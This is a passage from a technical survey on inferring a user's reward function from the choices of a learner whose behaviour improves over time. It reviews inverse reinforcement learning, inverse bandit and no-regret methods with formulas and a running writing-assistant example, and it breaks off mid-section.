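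Giles and Chan then built an environment with four states and three actions in which four different reward functions produce exactly the same Boltzmann behaviour, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching a demonstrator, however long it watches. But when they simulated a learner with β = 5 over 500 demonstrations, the probability the observer assigned to the true reward function rose to 1.

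The result was more mixed in the five-by-five grid. Over 150 repetitions, learners could be more informative than demonstrators with β = 2, but demonstrators were more informative with β = 10. A person who makes few mistakes shows a nearly optimal route each time, and in this grid that is more informative than watching them find it. In randomly generated environments with 16 reward functions, each of the learner's demonstrations revealed less than a demonstrator's, but together they revealed more, in most cases within the first 30 demonstrations. Giles and Chan explain that the demonstrator keeps answering one very informative question, what near-optimal behaviour looks like, whereas the learner answers many smaller questions about their latest experience.

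For one type of simulated learner, the early demonstrations were the most informative. Giles and Chan suggest this is because behaviour is easier to trace to a particular experience when the learner has had few experiences.

### How wrong can the model of the learner be?

Giles and Chan tested two kinds of error in the grid, each with 150 repetitions. One was confusing learners with demonstrators. An observer who mistook a learner for a demonstrator found out almost nothing about the reward function, and one who mistook a demonstrator for a learner did about as badly. An observer who assumes that every user is learning will therefore misread users who already know what they want.

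The other error was to recognise that the person was learning but assume the wrong value of λ, a parameter that controls how the learner judges a move. At λ = 0 they judge it by the immediate reward plus their current estimate of what the next position is worth, and at λ = 1 by the rewards they went on to collect. When the true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 ended up assigning at least 20% probability to the true reward function, up from 4% at the start. Only the worst mismatches did about as badly as ignoring learning.

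This is encouraging for anyone who can describe a user's learning only roughly. But the test was narrow. The observer always knew the learner's β, their starting estimates and how far they moved after each experience. The twenty-session example above came out even because the observer was wrong about the speed of learning, an error that the λ test does not cover. Giles and Chan also leave open whether their model suits human learning at all. (Evidence on how people really learn comes later.)

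### Reading rewards off changes in behaviour

Simulating a learner for each candidate reward function is practical only when there are few candidates. Other methods solve for the reward function directly from how behaviour changes from one stage of learning to the next.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, consider an observer who watches someone improve, infers the reward function, and hopes to outperform that person. They assume that at each stage the learner correctly evaluates every action given their present habits, then adopts new habits in which the probability of action a in situation s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking the action once and then continuing with the old habits, and α corresponds to 1/β.

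If the observer knows the old habits π₁ and the new habits π₂, they can run this rule backwards:

r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ × E[ KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) in the next situation ] + terms that do not affect which behaviour is best.

The discount factor γ sets how much the learner cares about later rewards. The KL term measures how much the learner's habits in the next situation have just changed.

With a single situation and no later consequences, only the first term matters. The difference in reward between two options is then α times the logarithm of the ratio of their new probabilities. This is the Boltzmann estimate from the draft and outline table, applied only to the latest habits. The estimate is right for sessions 11 to 20 because the user had learned the true values by then. If the user had only gone from choosing the draft eight times in ten to six times in ten, the formula would give +0.20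 and rank the draft first, even though the user was moving away from it.

Ramponi and colleagues object to the assumption of constant improvement, since human learning includes mistakes and setbacks. They assume instead that the learner adjusts their habits in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, by a step that may be too large or too small. For the draft and outline user, let p be the probability of taking the outline. A gradient learner changes the log-odds of the outline by

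step size × p(1 − p) × (value of outline − value of draft).

If the user goes from choosing drafts eight times in ten to six, the log-odds of choosing the outline rise by 0.98. Since p(1 − p) was 0.16, the step size times the difference in value must be about 6.1. This product is positive, so the outline is better, even though the user still mostly chooses drafts. The change doesn't determine the size of the difference, because a difference of 0.7 with a step size of 8.8 fits as well as a difference of 7 with a step size of 0.88.

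The general version describes the learner's habits by a list of parameters θ and the reward function by weights w on known features. The observer looks for the weights that best explain all the observed steps:

minimise over w: Σ ‖ θ_(t+1) − θ_t − α_t G_t w ‖².

G_t is a matrix of how much each feature's expected total changes with each parameter, and α_t is now the step size at stage t. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. When the observer sees only behaviour, they first fit θ to the behaviour at each stage, then alternate between estimating the step sizes and the weights.

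Ramponi and colleagues compared their method with that of Jacq and colleagues on a grid with five regions of different value. They simulated four kinds of learner, only one of which explicitly followed the gradient. Their method recovered the weights for all four. The older method failed on the gradient learner and needed more learning steps for two of the others. In two simulated robot tasks, an observer trained on the weights from their method performed well, though it learned more slowly in one. The older method failed on the task of making a one-legged robot hop.

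These observers had plenty of data. In the robot tasks, sixteen copies of the learner ran in parallel at each stage, and the recorded trajectories were 2,000 steps long. Even so, Ramponi and colleagues used only stages 10 to 20, because the earlier ones were too noisy. An assistant may see only one choice before the user's habits change again. It also cannot discard the early sessions, because that is when it most needs to know what the user wants.

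### The inverse bandit

Guo and colleagues study what an observer can learn from one person making one choice at a time. In their inverse bandit problem, the learner pulls arms and sees random rewards between 0 and 1, while the observer sees only which arm the learner pulled in each round. The observer must estimate each arm's average reward μ_i. Because the observer can infer only differences in reward from the choices, Guo and colleagues also tell the observer the average reward μ* of the best arm, though not which arm it is. The observer then has to estimate the gap Δ_i between each other arm and the best.

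Ranking the arms is easy after enough rounds, because a competent learner pulls better arms more often. Estimating the gaps is harder, and Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how well anyone can do it. If E[n_i] is the expected number of times the learner pulls arm i, then

expected error in μ_i ≥ (1/16) × min( 1/√E[n_i], 1 ).

More exactly, for any bandit whose arms pay 0 or 1, with averages between ¼ and ¾, there is another bandit that differs only in arm i, and every estimator has at least this much error on one of the two. The bound applies to every learning rule, even one the observer knows in full.

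The proof depends on how well an observer could distinguish the two bandits, whose averages for arm i differ by ε. Each pull of that arm provides evidence of at most about (16/3)ε², measured by KL divergence, and pulls of other arms provide none. Guo and colleagues set ε to about 0.31/√E[n_i], so that the probability of any event, including any particular record of choices, differs by at most one half between the two bandits. The observer therefore cannot reliably tell them apart and must be wrong by at least ε/4 on average in one of them, which gives the bound.

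The argument holds even if the observer also sees every reward. So the limit comes from how often the user tried an option, and an observer cannot learn more about outlines from the user's choices than the user could have learned from their own experience.

### What a good learner costs the observer

Efficient bandit algorithms try a poor arm only about log T times in T rounds, so the bound falls very slowly. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2 and that of 100 million is 18.4, so going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million only doubles the number of times the learner tries the poor arm. This lowers the bound by a factor of √2, from about 0.021 to 0.015 if we take log T itself as the count. Halving the bound from 0.021 would take 10¹⁶ rounds. At one session a day, a user would need 27 years to reach 10,000.

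A learner's preferences are easier to infer when the learner explores more. Guo and colleagues consider learners whose regret grows like T^α, where a larger α means more exploration. (This α is unrelated to the step sizes above.) Such a learner tries a poor arm a number of times proportional to (T^α − 1)/α. With α = 0.25, increasing T from 10,000 to 100 million rounds multiplies that number by 11 and lowers the bound by a factor of 3.3 instead of √2.

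With two arms, regret equals the gap Δ times the number of pulls of the worse arm, so the best achievable error is proportional to √(Δ/regret), up to a logarithmic factor. To halve the observer's error, the user has to lose four times as much reward. This may be acceptable to someone running experiments with a bandit algorithm, since the experiments have already happened and using the record loses no further reward. But an assistant is supposed to reduce its user's regret, and it cannot learn from the poor sessions it helps the user avoid.

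### Estimating how bad an abandoned option was

Guo and colleagues also show that an observer can nearly reach this limit when the learner follows one of two well-known rules. Both give every arm a margin of uncertainty that shrinks as the learner tries it more. In the version with the least exploration, the margin after n tries is

C(n) = √( 2 ln T / n ).

A learner who follows successive elimination tries all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its average is more than two margins below the best average. When they drop it, the difference between the averages is therefore close to two margins. The observer cannot see the averages, but they can see the last time the learner pulled the arm and count how often the learner had tried it by then, which gives

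estimated gap = 2 × C(n_i).

For example, if T is 10,000, the estimated gap is 0.61 when the learner drops an arm after 200 tries and 0.30 when they drop it after 800.

An upper-confidence learner works differently. In each round they pull the arm with the highest sum of average and margin, so they give uncertain arms the benefit of the doubt and may return to a poor arm much later. The observer looks for the last time the learner pulled the poor arm before going back to the favourite. Around then the two sums were almost equal, so the gap is close to the difference between the margins:

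estimated gap = C(n_i) − C(n_best).

If the learner had tried the poor arm 50 times and the favourite 5,000 times, this gives 0.61 − 0.06 = 0.55.

With either rule, the error shrinks at the same rate as the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor. A cruder estimator, which uses only the total number of pulls and the fact that it is roughly proportional to ln T/Δ², does not converge to the right answer. If the observer knows the form of the margin but not its constant, they can still recover the gaps up to a common factor. They can then learn, for example, that one option falls twice as far short of the best as another.

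Confusing the two rules is more serious. Suppose the user's true gap is 0.7, as between the outline and the draft, and T is 10,000. An upper-confidence learner would take about 33 drafts over the whole period, and an elimination learner would take about 150 before dropping them. An observer who put the 33 drafts into the elimination formula would estimate a gap of 1.49, which is impossible for rewards between 0 and 1. Both rules are also much more cautious than the user in the running example, who changed habits after trying two outlines.

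The experiments agree with the theory. Guo and colleagues simulated upper-confidence learners with two arms worth 1 and ½, and plotted the squared error against the learner's regret. The curves for different amounts of exploration fell on one line, with squared error inversely proportional to regret. With four arms worth 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, the worst arms were the hardest to estimate, because the learner stopped trying them soonest. An assistant will therefore estimate the user's preferences least accurately for the options they like least.

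They also applied the method to battery charging, where each arm is a charging protocol and the reward is the battery's expected lifetime. The lifetimes came from real measurements and physical simulation. The learner was an upper-confidence algorithm that chose which protocol to test next. With 20 protocols, the estimates improved as the record grew longer. The application is realistic because engineers do use such algorithms and can look up their settings, which isn't possible when the learner is a person.

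### A learner whose choices reveal nothing

Guo and colleagues show that assuming only that the user is a no-regret learner is not enough to avoid modelling the details of how they learn. Their simple counterexample is a learner called explore-then-commit, which picks arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then always pulls the arm with the best average so far. Over 1,000 sessions, this user would choose between drafts and outlines at random for the first 100 and take outlines for the remaining 900. Total regret grows like T^(2/3), so this is a no-regret learner.

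The record shows which option won. It shows nothing useful about the margin, because the user would have behaved in the same way if the outline had been better by 0.3 instead of 0.7. This is not for lack of exploration. The user has tried about 50 drafts, for which the lower bound would allow an error as small as 0.009, but no observer can get near that. Nor does it help to know the rule, since the observer could have a complete description of explore-then-commit and be no better off. To reveal the size of a gap, a learner has to behave differently when the gap is different. (The impossibility result for unknown learning rules belongs to the next section.)

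Real users probably respond to how bad an option is, so explore-then-commit is unlikely to describe many of them. But it comes close for a user who spends a trial week testing several kinds of help and then sticks with one.

### Recovering beliefs instead of rewards

The learning rules that Guo and colleagues invert are deterministic apart from the rewards and the breaking of ties. They note that people are known to randomise, but leave such learners to future work. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) study randomised learners in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*. Their observer also estimates a different quantity, which is how much better the learner currently *believes* one arm to be than another. The demonstrator model measured this quantity by accident in the first ten sessions of the user with the drafts and outlines.

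The best-known learner of this kind uses Thompson sampling. For each arm, they have a belief with mean μ_a and standard deviation σ_a. In each round, they draw one value from each belief and pull the arm with the highest draw. They often pick an uncertain arm because its draw varies widely. As they learn, they settle on one arm. Their choices vary because they are uncertain, whereas in the Boltzmann model choices vary because of a constant rate of mistakes.

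Thompson sampling has no convenient formula for the choice probabilities, so Petriconi and colleagues use a close approximation:

q_a = v( (μ_a − κ) / σ_a ).

Here q_a is the probability of choosing arm a, v is a fixed increasing function such as the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The observer can run this backwards if they know the q's. They can also work out the σ's without seeing any rewards, because a belief about an average narrows at a rate that depends only on the number of tries. With a starting variance σ₀² and reward noise of variance s²,

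σ_a² = 1 / ( 1/σ₀² + n_a/s² ).

Solving for the means gives μ_a = σ_a v⁻¹(q_a) + κ. The unknown κ is the same for all arms, so it cancels out of the difference between two of them:

μ_a − μ_b = σ_a v⁻¹(q_a) − σ_b v⁻¹(q_b).

Suppose both variances are 1 and v is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose also that after eight drafts and two outlines, the user would choose the draft with probability 0.8. The standard deviations are then 0.33 for the draft and 0.58 for the outline, and the user believes the draft is better by 0.77. If the probability were still 0.8 after 80 drafts and 20 outlines, the believed difference would be only 0.28, because a person with that much experience who still chooses the outline one time in five must think the two are nearly equal. The Boltzmann model with β = 2 gives a difference of 0.69 in both cases.

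### Why the inversion fails once the user has settled

When choices are nearly certain, small errors in the probabilities cause large errors in the inferred beliefs. In the example with ten sessions, raising the probability of the draft from 80% to 81% changes the inferred belief by 0.03, while raising it from 98.9% to 99.9% changes it by 0.73. If the observer estimates the probability from a record that contains only drafts, the inferred difference is infinite.

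Petriconi and colleagues count only the rounds in which the learner picks something other than their most frequent choice, and in which both that pick and the most frequent choice have a probability of at least a threshold γ. Their main measure of error multiplies the average error in these rounds by the share of rounds that qualify. It tends to zero as the learner settles, but partly because fewer rounds qualify. In their simulations, the average error within the qualifying rounds levelled off while the combined measure kept falling, so the fall does not show that the observer was getting better at inferring the learner's beliefs.

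A separate difficulty is that the observer sees choices and not probabilities. One choice cannot identify a probability, so in one set of simulations the learner updated their beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 rounds, and the observer used the frequencies within each of these batches. Larger batches gave better estimates of the probabilities. A higher γ made the inversion more stable but left fewer rounds to invert. Petriconi and colleagues prove that with K arms and B batches of n choices, every estimated probability is within

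√( ln(2KB/δ) / (2n) )

of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the writing user, with two options, two batches of ten sessions and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.50, which says almost nothing about a probability. Their guarantee for the beliefs requires an error below 0.25, and so at least 41 sessions per batch in which the user's beliefs do not change.

Petriconi and colleagues also tested learners who did not follow the assumed formula. With four arms and 2,000 rounds, they gave the observer the exact choice probabilities of learners who used Thompson sampling and two other randomised rules, and inverted those probabilities with the approximate formula. For a learner who followed the same kind of formula with a different v, the error was moderate and did not grow without limit. These tests used γ = 0.4, so both options had to have probabilities of at least 40%. The user with the drafts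 and outlines would never meet this condition, because they split their choices 80 to 20 in both periods. The researchers also excluded simulated runs in which the learner departed too far from the formula for their theorem to apply.

In the simulation closest to an assistant's situation, the observer estimated the current probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 choices while the learner kept learning. The error generally shrank as the learner's habits settled. Petriconi and colleagues offer no guarantee for this version, because the probabilities change over the choices used to estimate them.

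### What an assistant gains and loses by aiming at beliefs

Guo and colleagues' lower bound limits how well an observer can estimate true rewards, not beliefs. An assistant that estimates the user's beliefs does not need the user to keep trying poor options, and the rounds it can use are the early ones, when the user is exploring. A belief estimate can also be correct when the user is wrong. In session ten, "This user currently thinks drafts are better by about 0.8" can be a correct description, whereas any reward estimate from the same choices has to assume something about what the user will eventually discover.

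The user's choices alone show only what the user believes, not what they prefer. An assistant that treats the recovered belief as the user's preference will still make drafts the default. To find out that the belief is wrong, it needs other evidence of what outlines are worth to this user, such as ratings. With both the belief and that evidence, the assistant can tell whether the user takes drafts because they like them or because they have misjudged outlines. Petriconi and colleagues also raise a privacy concern, since beliefs recovered from behaviour may reveal sensitive preferences.

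The method is also weakest on the beliefs that most need correcting. Someone who gave up on outlines after two bad ones will soon choose drafts almost every time. The assistant then cannot infer how much worse they think outlines are, and the user gets no new experience with outlines that could change their mind.

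## Assuming only that the user improves

Nobody can look up how a person learns, so some researchers conclude that the observer shouldn't try to describe the user's learning. They assume only that the user does well enough in the long run, by whatever procedure, and ask which preferences are compatible with that. Such a weak assumption is more likely to be true of a real user, but it may also be compatible with many different preferences.

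### Values that fit low regret

The idea comes from research on advertising auctions. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) wanted to infer what a click is worth to an advertiser on a search engine. Advertisers bid an amount per click, the search engine ranks them by bid and a quality score, and each pays the lowest bid that would have kept their position. Economists usually infer values from bids by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone bids as well as they can given the others' bids. Nekipelov and colleagues think this is unrealistic in a market that changes constantly. They assume only that the advertiser's average profit was at most ε below the average profit from the best fixed bid.

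The search engine can recalculate past auctions with any other bid b′ and find the change in clicks, ΔP, and in cost, ΔC. If a click is worth v to the advertiser, their regret is at most ε exactly when, for every b′,

v × ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε.

Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 4 more clicks a day for $8 more, and a lower bid 5 fewer clicks for $5 less. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth at most $2, because otherwise they should have bid more, and at least $1, because otherwise they should have bid less. If we allow a regret of $2 a day, the range widens to between $0.60 and $2.50.

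Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs (v, ε) that pass every such test the rationalizable set. They prove that it is convex, and that for each ε the possible values form a single interval, which may be empty. If the 4 extra clicks had cost only $3, no value would fit zero regret, because a click would have to be worth both at most $0.75 and at least $1. The smallest regret that fits would then be $0.56 a day, with a click worth $0.89. Under mild conditions, as more auctions are sampled, the estimated set approaches the true one at the same rate as estimates that assume equilibrium, up to a logarithmic factor.

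They applied this to a week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts that changed their bids often. For each listing, they took the value that made the advertiser's regret smallest relative to profit. In a typical account, about 30% of listings fitted almost zero regret, and the rest were spread roughly evenly up to 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that advertisers were still learning how to bid on many of the latter. Nobody observed what the clicks were really worth, so these data cannot show whether the inferred values were right. (Laboratory tests, where the experimenter sets the values, come later.)

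### What the observer gains from prices

In an auction, the observer knows the price of every alternative bid. The user choosing between drafts and outlines pays no such price. They took each option ten times, and the outline is better by 0.7, so their total regret is 7. If the observer knows only that the total regret is at most 7, either option could be better than the other by up to 0.7.

If the user takes only outlines from session 21 to session 1,000, the observer can rule out that the draft is better by more than 7/990, or about 0.007. The outline could still be better by as much as 0.7, because the user takes no more drafts. A fixed limit of 7 on total regret also lets the observer rule out more than typical guarantees for learners would, since those let total regret keep growing. If it can grow like the square root of the number of sessions, it can reach about 32 after 1,000 sessions,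 and ten drafts would then be compatible with the outline being better by any amount up to about 3.2.

Now suppose that outlines sometimes take longer, and that the observer knows how much the wait lowers an outline's value to the user. The user takes the outline 100 times when the wait lowers its value by 0.6, and the draft 100 times when the wait lowers it by 0.8. If the user's total regret is still at most 7, the outline must be better than the draft by between 0.53 and 0.87 before subtracting the effect of the wait. The observer can therefore estimate the size of the preference without assuming anything about how the user learns. The difficulty is expressing the wait on the same scale as the value of the text, whereas in advertising the price and the value are both in money.

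*Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) uses changing prices to predict what a learner will do. The method keeps the set of all values consistent with the learner's past choices and a known limit on regret. In each round, it predicts the arm that would be best for the largest share of this set, given the current prices. If there are k arms and the learner's regret over T rounds is at most f(T), the regret of the predictions is at most of order k⁴ × (f(T) + 1) × ln T. Alaei and colleagues remark that if prices did not change, one could simply predict the arm that the learner has chosen most often.

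### Two learners and three standards of success

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study the case without prices. Their first model is the no-regret learner. They assume only that its total regret after T choices is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T.

Their second model is the Boltzmann learner, who applies the Boltzmann formula to their current estimate of the rewards, R̂_t. The estimates must converge to the true rewards R* fast enough that

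Σ_t max_a | R̂_t(a) − R*(a) | ≤ f(T),

where f grows at most like T^α for some α below 1. β stays fixed, so this person comes to know what every option is worth but never stops making mistakes.

Both models also have a version with several situations, in which a choice can affect which comes next. Regret then compares the learner's expected total reward with that of someone who behaves optimally from the start. For the Boltzmann learner, the condition on the estimates applies to each situation separately and depends on how often the learner has been in it.

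The observer estimates the reward before every choice, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues add up the errors in these estimates over time. The observer succeeds if the total grows more slowly than T. They measure the errors in three ways, which have very different requirements. Suppose the observer thinks the outline is better by 0.1 instead of 0.7.

- The best-response error is the reward lost by taking the option that the estimate ranks first. Here it is zero, because the estimate ranks the outline first.
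- The KL error compares the choice probabilities that the estimated and the true rewards imply. With β = 2, the estimate implies that the user takes the outline 55% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. The error is 0.16.
- The norm error is the largest error in any single reward. If the estimated rewards have the same sum as the true ones, each of the two is off by 0.3.

The table gives their results.

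| Learner | Situations | Best-response error | KL error | Norm error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | One | Guarantee | Impossible | Impossible |
| No-regret | Several | Guarantee claimed | Impossible | Impossible |
| Boltzmann | One | Conjecture | Conjecture | Guarantee |
| Boltzmann | Several | Conjecture | Conjecture | Guarantee, with rare situations counting less |

At least with a single situation, the norm guarantee already implies that the other two errors grow more slowly than T once the user has tried every option. This is because, if no reward is off by more than e, the option ranked first is at most 2e worse than the best, and the KL error is at most 2βe. The only open question is whether an observer can reach the particular rates that Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture.

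### Copying the last choice

The guarantee for no-regret learners has a very short proof. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Before the first choice, the observer guesses. After that, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the user chose last and 0 to everything else. The best option under this estimate is always the user's previous choice, so the observer's error in session t is exactly the regret of the user in session t − 1. The first guess costs at most 1, and the errors after it add up to the user's regret over the first T − 1 sessions. This gives

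total best-response error ≤ 1 + f(T).

The observer imitates the user with a delay of one session. In the first ten sessions of the writing example, it ranks the draft first after every draft, so it repeats the user's mistakes. An assistant that relies on this guarantee can do about as well as its user in the long run, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to do better or to be right any sooner. The estimated rewards can also only identify the favourite, because they assign zero to every other option, including one the user likes almost as much.

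Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that finding only the best action may not be very useful in practice, and that one may want reward functions that still produce the desired behaviour in a different environment.

### Why low regret cannot reveal the rest

Suppose a user always takes option 1 out of two. The user has no regret whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or both ½. An observer that sees only the choices must therefore produce the same estimates in both cases.

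These two reward functions differ by ½ in each reward. By the triangle inequality, the norm errors of any estimate in the two cases add up to at least ½. Over T sessions they add up to at least T/2, so the total error is at least T/4 in at least one case. More data does not help, because every further choice is the same.

The same argument works for the KL error if one applies it to the choice probabilities that the two reward functions imply. The published proof leaves out a step, because it applies the argument to the rewards and then uses an inequality about probabilities, but the result holds.

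The theorem is about the worst case, a user who picks the best option from the first day and never tries anything else. Such a user is hardly a learner, and many real users may reveal more. The theorem shows only that low regret *by itself* does not determine the rewards. But an assistant will meet users close to this worst case, who settle on outlines early and never go back.

### Averaging the choices of a Boltzmann learner

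A Boltzmann learner goes on choosing worse options at a rate that depends on how much worse they are. To use this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat the share of past choices that went to each option, p_t(a), as if it were a settled choice probability:

R_t(a) = (1/β) × [ ln p_t(a) − average of ln p_t over all options ] + constant.

The constant fixes the sum of the rewards, which we can't infer from choices. With two options, this is the formula that gave +0.69 after the first ten sessions with the writing user and 0 after twenty.

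The proof that the estimator recovers from misleading early choices has three steps. With high probability, the observed shares are close to the average of the probabilities with which the learner chose. That average approaches the probabilities of a fully informed user, since the learner's estimates converge. Finally, taking logarithms magnifies any remaining error in the shares, most of all for options that the user rarely takes. With K options and probability at least 1 − δ, the norm error at time t is at most

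(2 / (κ_t β)) × √( 2 ln(2K(T − 1)/δ) / (t − 1) ) + (1/κ_t) × f(t − 1)/(t − 1).

The first term comes from random variation in the choices and the second from the learner's errors. κ_t is the smallest probability of any option, either in the observed shares or for a fully informed user. If f grows like √T, the total error grows only slightly faster than √T.

The bound depends heavily on κ_t. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, a fully informed user chooses the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^β), so 1/κ_t is at least 1 + e^β. This minimum is 3.7 at β = 1 and 149 at β = 5. By this bound, a more reliable user's preferences are much harder to infer.

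The bound overstates the error from random variation. For a user who has finished learning, the standard error of the estimated difference after n choices is about 2.3/√n at β = 1 and 2.5/√n at β = 5. It rises steeply only for users who are more reliable still, reaching about 15/√n at β = 10.

Early mistakes can bias the estimate. Suppose a user takes the worse option in each of their first ten choices and then behaves like a fully informed user for 990 more. At β = 1, the expected counts give an estimated difference of 0.96 instead of 1. At β = 5 they give 0.82, because the user takes the worse option only about seven times in the later choices, fewer than the ten early mistakes. Early mistakes therefore distort the estimate more when the user's later choices are more reliable.

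For the writing user, with β = 2 and a difference of 0.7, the first term of the bound is still 0.76 after 1,000 sessions (with δ = 0.05). An observer that declared both options equal would have a norm error of 0.35, and the first term takes more than 5,000 sessions to fall below that. The estimator does far better than its guarantee. If the user keeps taking the outline four times in five, its norm error after 1,000 sessions is under 0.02. The guarantee also applies only once the user has tried every option at least once, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues note could take a long time when there are many options.

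Neither model of the learner is a special case of the other. As the example of the writing user showed, a Boltzmann learner with a fixed β never reaches zero average regret. A no-regret learner may stop taking drafts, which a Boltzmann learner with a fixed β never does. The positive results for Boltzmann learners therefore do not carry over to no-regret learners. Inferring a Boltzmann learner's preferences also requires them to keep making mistakes. If β rose over time, a Boltzmann learner could also become a no-regret learner, but κ_t would then shrink towards zero and the guarantee would weaken.

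### Two steps that need repair

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also claim that a total KL error of at most f(T) implies a best-response error of order f(T). Their proof doesn't establish this rate. It uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two sets of choice probabilities by the *square root* of half their KL divergence. If the KL error per session averages f(T)/T, the probabilities can differ by about √(f(T)/(2T)). Multiplying by T gives a total of order

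√( T × f(T) ).

This is larger than f(T) whenever f(T) is smaller than T. For example, if T is 10,000 and f(T) is 100, this is 1,000. The total still grows more slowly than T, so an observer that succeeds by the KL measure also succeeds by the best-response measure, but at a slower rate.

The original rate still holds for a user whose best option is clearly better than the rest. For the writing user, any estimate that ranks the draft first has a KL error of at least 0.23 and loses 0.7 in reward, so the total best-response error is at most about 3.1 times the total KL error. But this factor grows without limit as the two options get closer in reward, so no single constant works for all users.

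The second problem is more serious. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the copying guarantee to several situations by letting the observer copy the user's last choice in the same situation. They state a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of situations, but give no separate proof, saying only that the same argument applies.

The bound doesn't apply if a choice is irreversible. Suppose a user starts by choosing between two courses and cannot switch later. One is worth 1 in every later session and the other is worth 0. The user picks the good one and has no regret. The observer has to name a choice before it has seen anything. If it names the other course, anyone who follows its estimates gets 0 in every later session, so the error is close to T, although the stated bound is 3. A better observer couldn't avoid this, because there is no evidence before the first choice.

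The extension does hold if choices do not affect which situation comes next. The observer then makes at most one uninformed guess per situation, and each later error repeats one that the user made. This condition may fit a user who brings unrelated texts to an assistant, but it fits poorly when an early decision shapes the later work, such as the choice of a structure for a book.

### Why the inverse bandit results do not contradict this

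The impossibility result is consistent with the work on inverse bandits, which assumes more about the learner. Guo and colleagues recovered the size of every gap from the choices of a single no-regret learner, but their observer knows which rule the learner follows, and under the rules they invert, the learner gives up on an option sooner when it is worse. The impossibility result applies to an observer whose method must work for every no-regret learner, including those whose choices would look the same whatever the gap.

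The observer has to know the user's learning rule, and exploration under that rule has to respond to the rewards. Their explore-then-commit learner showed that knowing the rule is no use without that response. If the observer doesn't know which responsive rule the user follows, it can't infer the gap from the number of drafts alone, because the same number implies a much larger gap under successive elimination than under the upper-confidence rule. It could probably tell these two rules apart by when the drafts occurred, but it would need to know in advance that they were the only candidates.

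Petriconi and colleagues take a middle course, in which the observer needs to know only that the learner is close to a reference rule. They measure how far the learner's choice probabilities differ from those of the reference rule after the same experience, and how far the learner's beliefs about the gaps differ. A learner who has the same starting beliefs as the reference rule and updates them by Bayes' rule has no mismatch in beliefs. For a person who updates differently, the full mismatch in beliefs goes into the error bound. The theorem also requires the learner's choice probabilities to be within 0.25 of the reference rule's. The approach therefore still depends on knowing roughly how the user learns, and it recovers the user's beliefs instead of the true rewards.

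### Rewards compatible with imperfect behaviour

An observer can keep every reward function that fits the behaviour instead of picking one, as Nekipelov and colleagues do with values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies this to demonstrators who are all imperfect. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a limit ε_k on how far k's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The observer keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. It scales the rewards to add up to 1 so that the limits are comparable.

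A new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set comes close to the rewards under which the truly optimal behaviour is optimal when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the declared limits are small. They prove the same when, for every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator would exceed their declared limit if that function were the true one. This second condition does not require any demonstrator to be near-optimal.

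They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew and used only one shortcut. Under the reward function their method inferred, the truly optimal behaviour scored 0.389 below the maximum with one demonstrator and 0.043 below it with twenty. For a Boltzmann-type method the shortfall stayed at about 0.55, because the method treated ignoring a shortcut as a preference. In another test, demonstrator k knew the first k shortcuts, like one person at successive stages of learning. The shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002, compared with 0.594 to 0.330 for the Boltzmann-type method, though the twentieth demonstrator was an expert who knew every shortcut. Kim and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they trained a language model on arithmetic tasks from five demonstrators who could each use one tool.

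We can apply the method to the writing user by treating the two periods as two demonstrators. The user fell short by 0.56 per session in the first ten sessions and by 0.14 in the next ten. If the observer declares these values as the limits, the compatible differences in favour of the outline run from −0.175 to +0.70. This set includes the true value, +0.70, but also negative values, which would mean that the user slightly prefers drafts. If the observer instead declares 0.14 for both periods, the set runs from −0.175 to +0.175 and excludes the true value. Failing to allow for early learning therefore causes the same kind of error here as in the Boltzmann model.

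The set also always contains the reward function that values everything equally, under which nobody ever makes a mistake. When there are no prices, minimising regret, as Nekipelov and colleagues do, would therefore select this uninformative function. Kim and colleagues avoid it by choosing the reward function under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a baseline known to be poor. They suggest random choice if no better baseline is available. Over the twenty sessions, the writing user took each option ten times, as random choice would, so with that baseline the criterion cannot distinguish between reward functions.

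Kim and colleagues say that a weakness of the method is that the limits must be declared. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. For a user who is still learning, the right limit differs in each period, and setting it requires knowing how wrong the user was at the time.

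## Preferences that change over time

All the learner models so far assume that the user's reward function is fixed and that only the user's knowledge or habits improve. If the writing user's preference drifted instead, the separate estimates for the first and second ten sessions are both correct, and the observer's only mistake was pooling them.

Under drift, an assistant can't expect its estimate to settle on one answer. It has to track the user's current state and accept that an estimate can go out of date without anyone having made a mistake. The personalised reward models of Cai and colleagues and others cannot do this, because they give each user a single set of weights. (Some of the change may come from the assistant itself, which a later section takes up.)

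### A user state that the assistant never sees

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, describe the user at conversation t by a state

u_t = (v_t1, …, v_tK),

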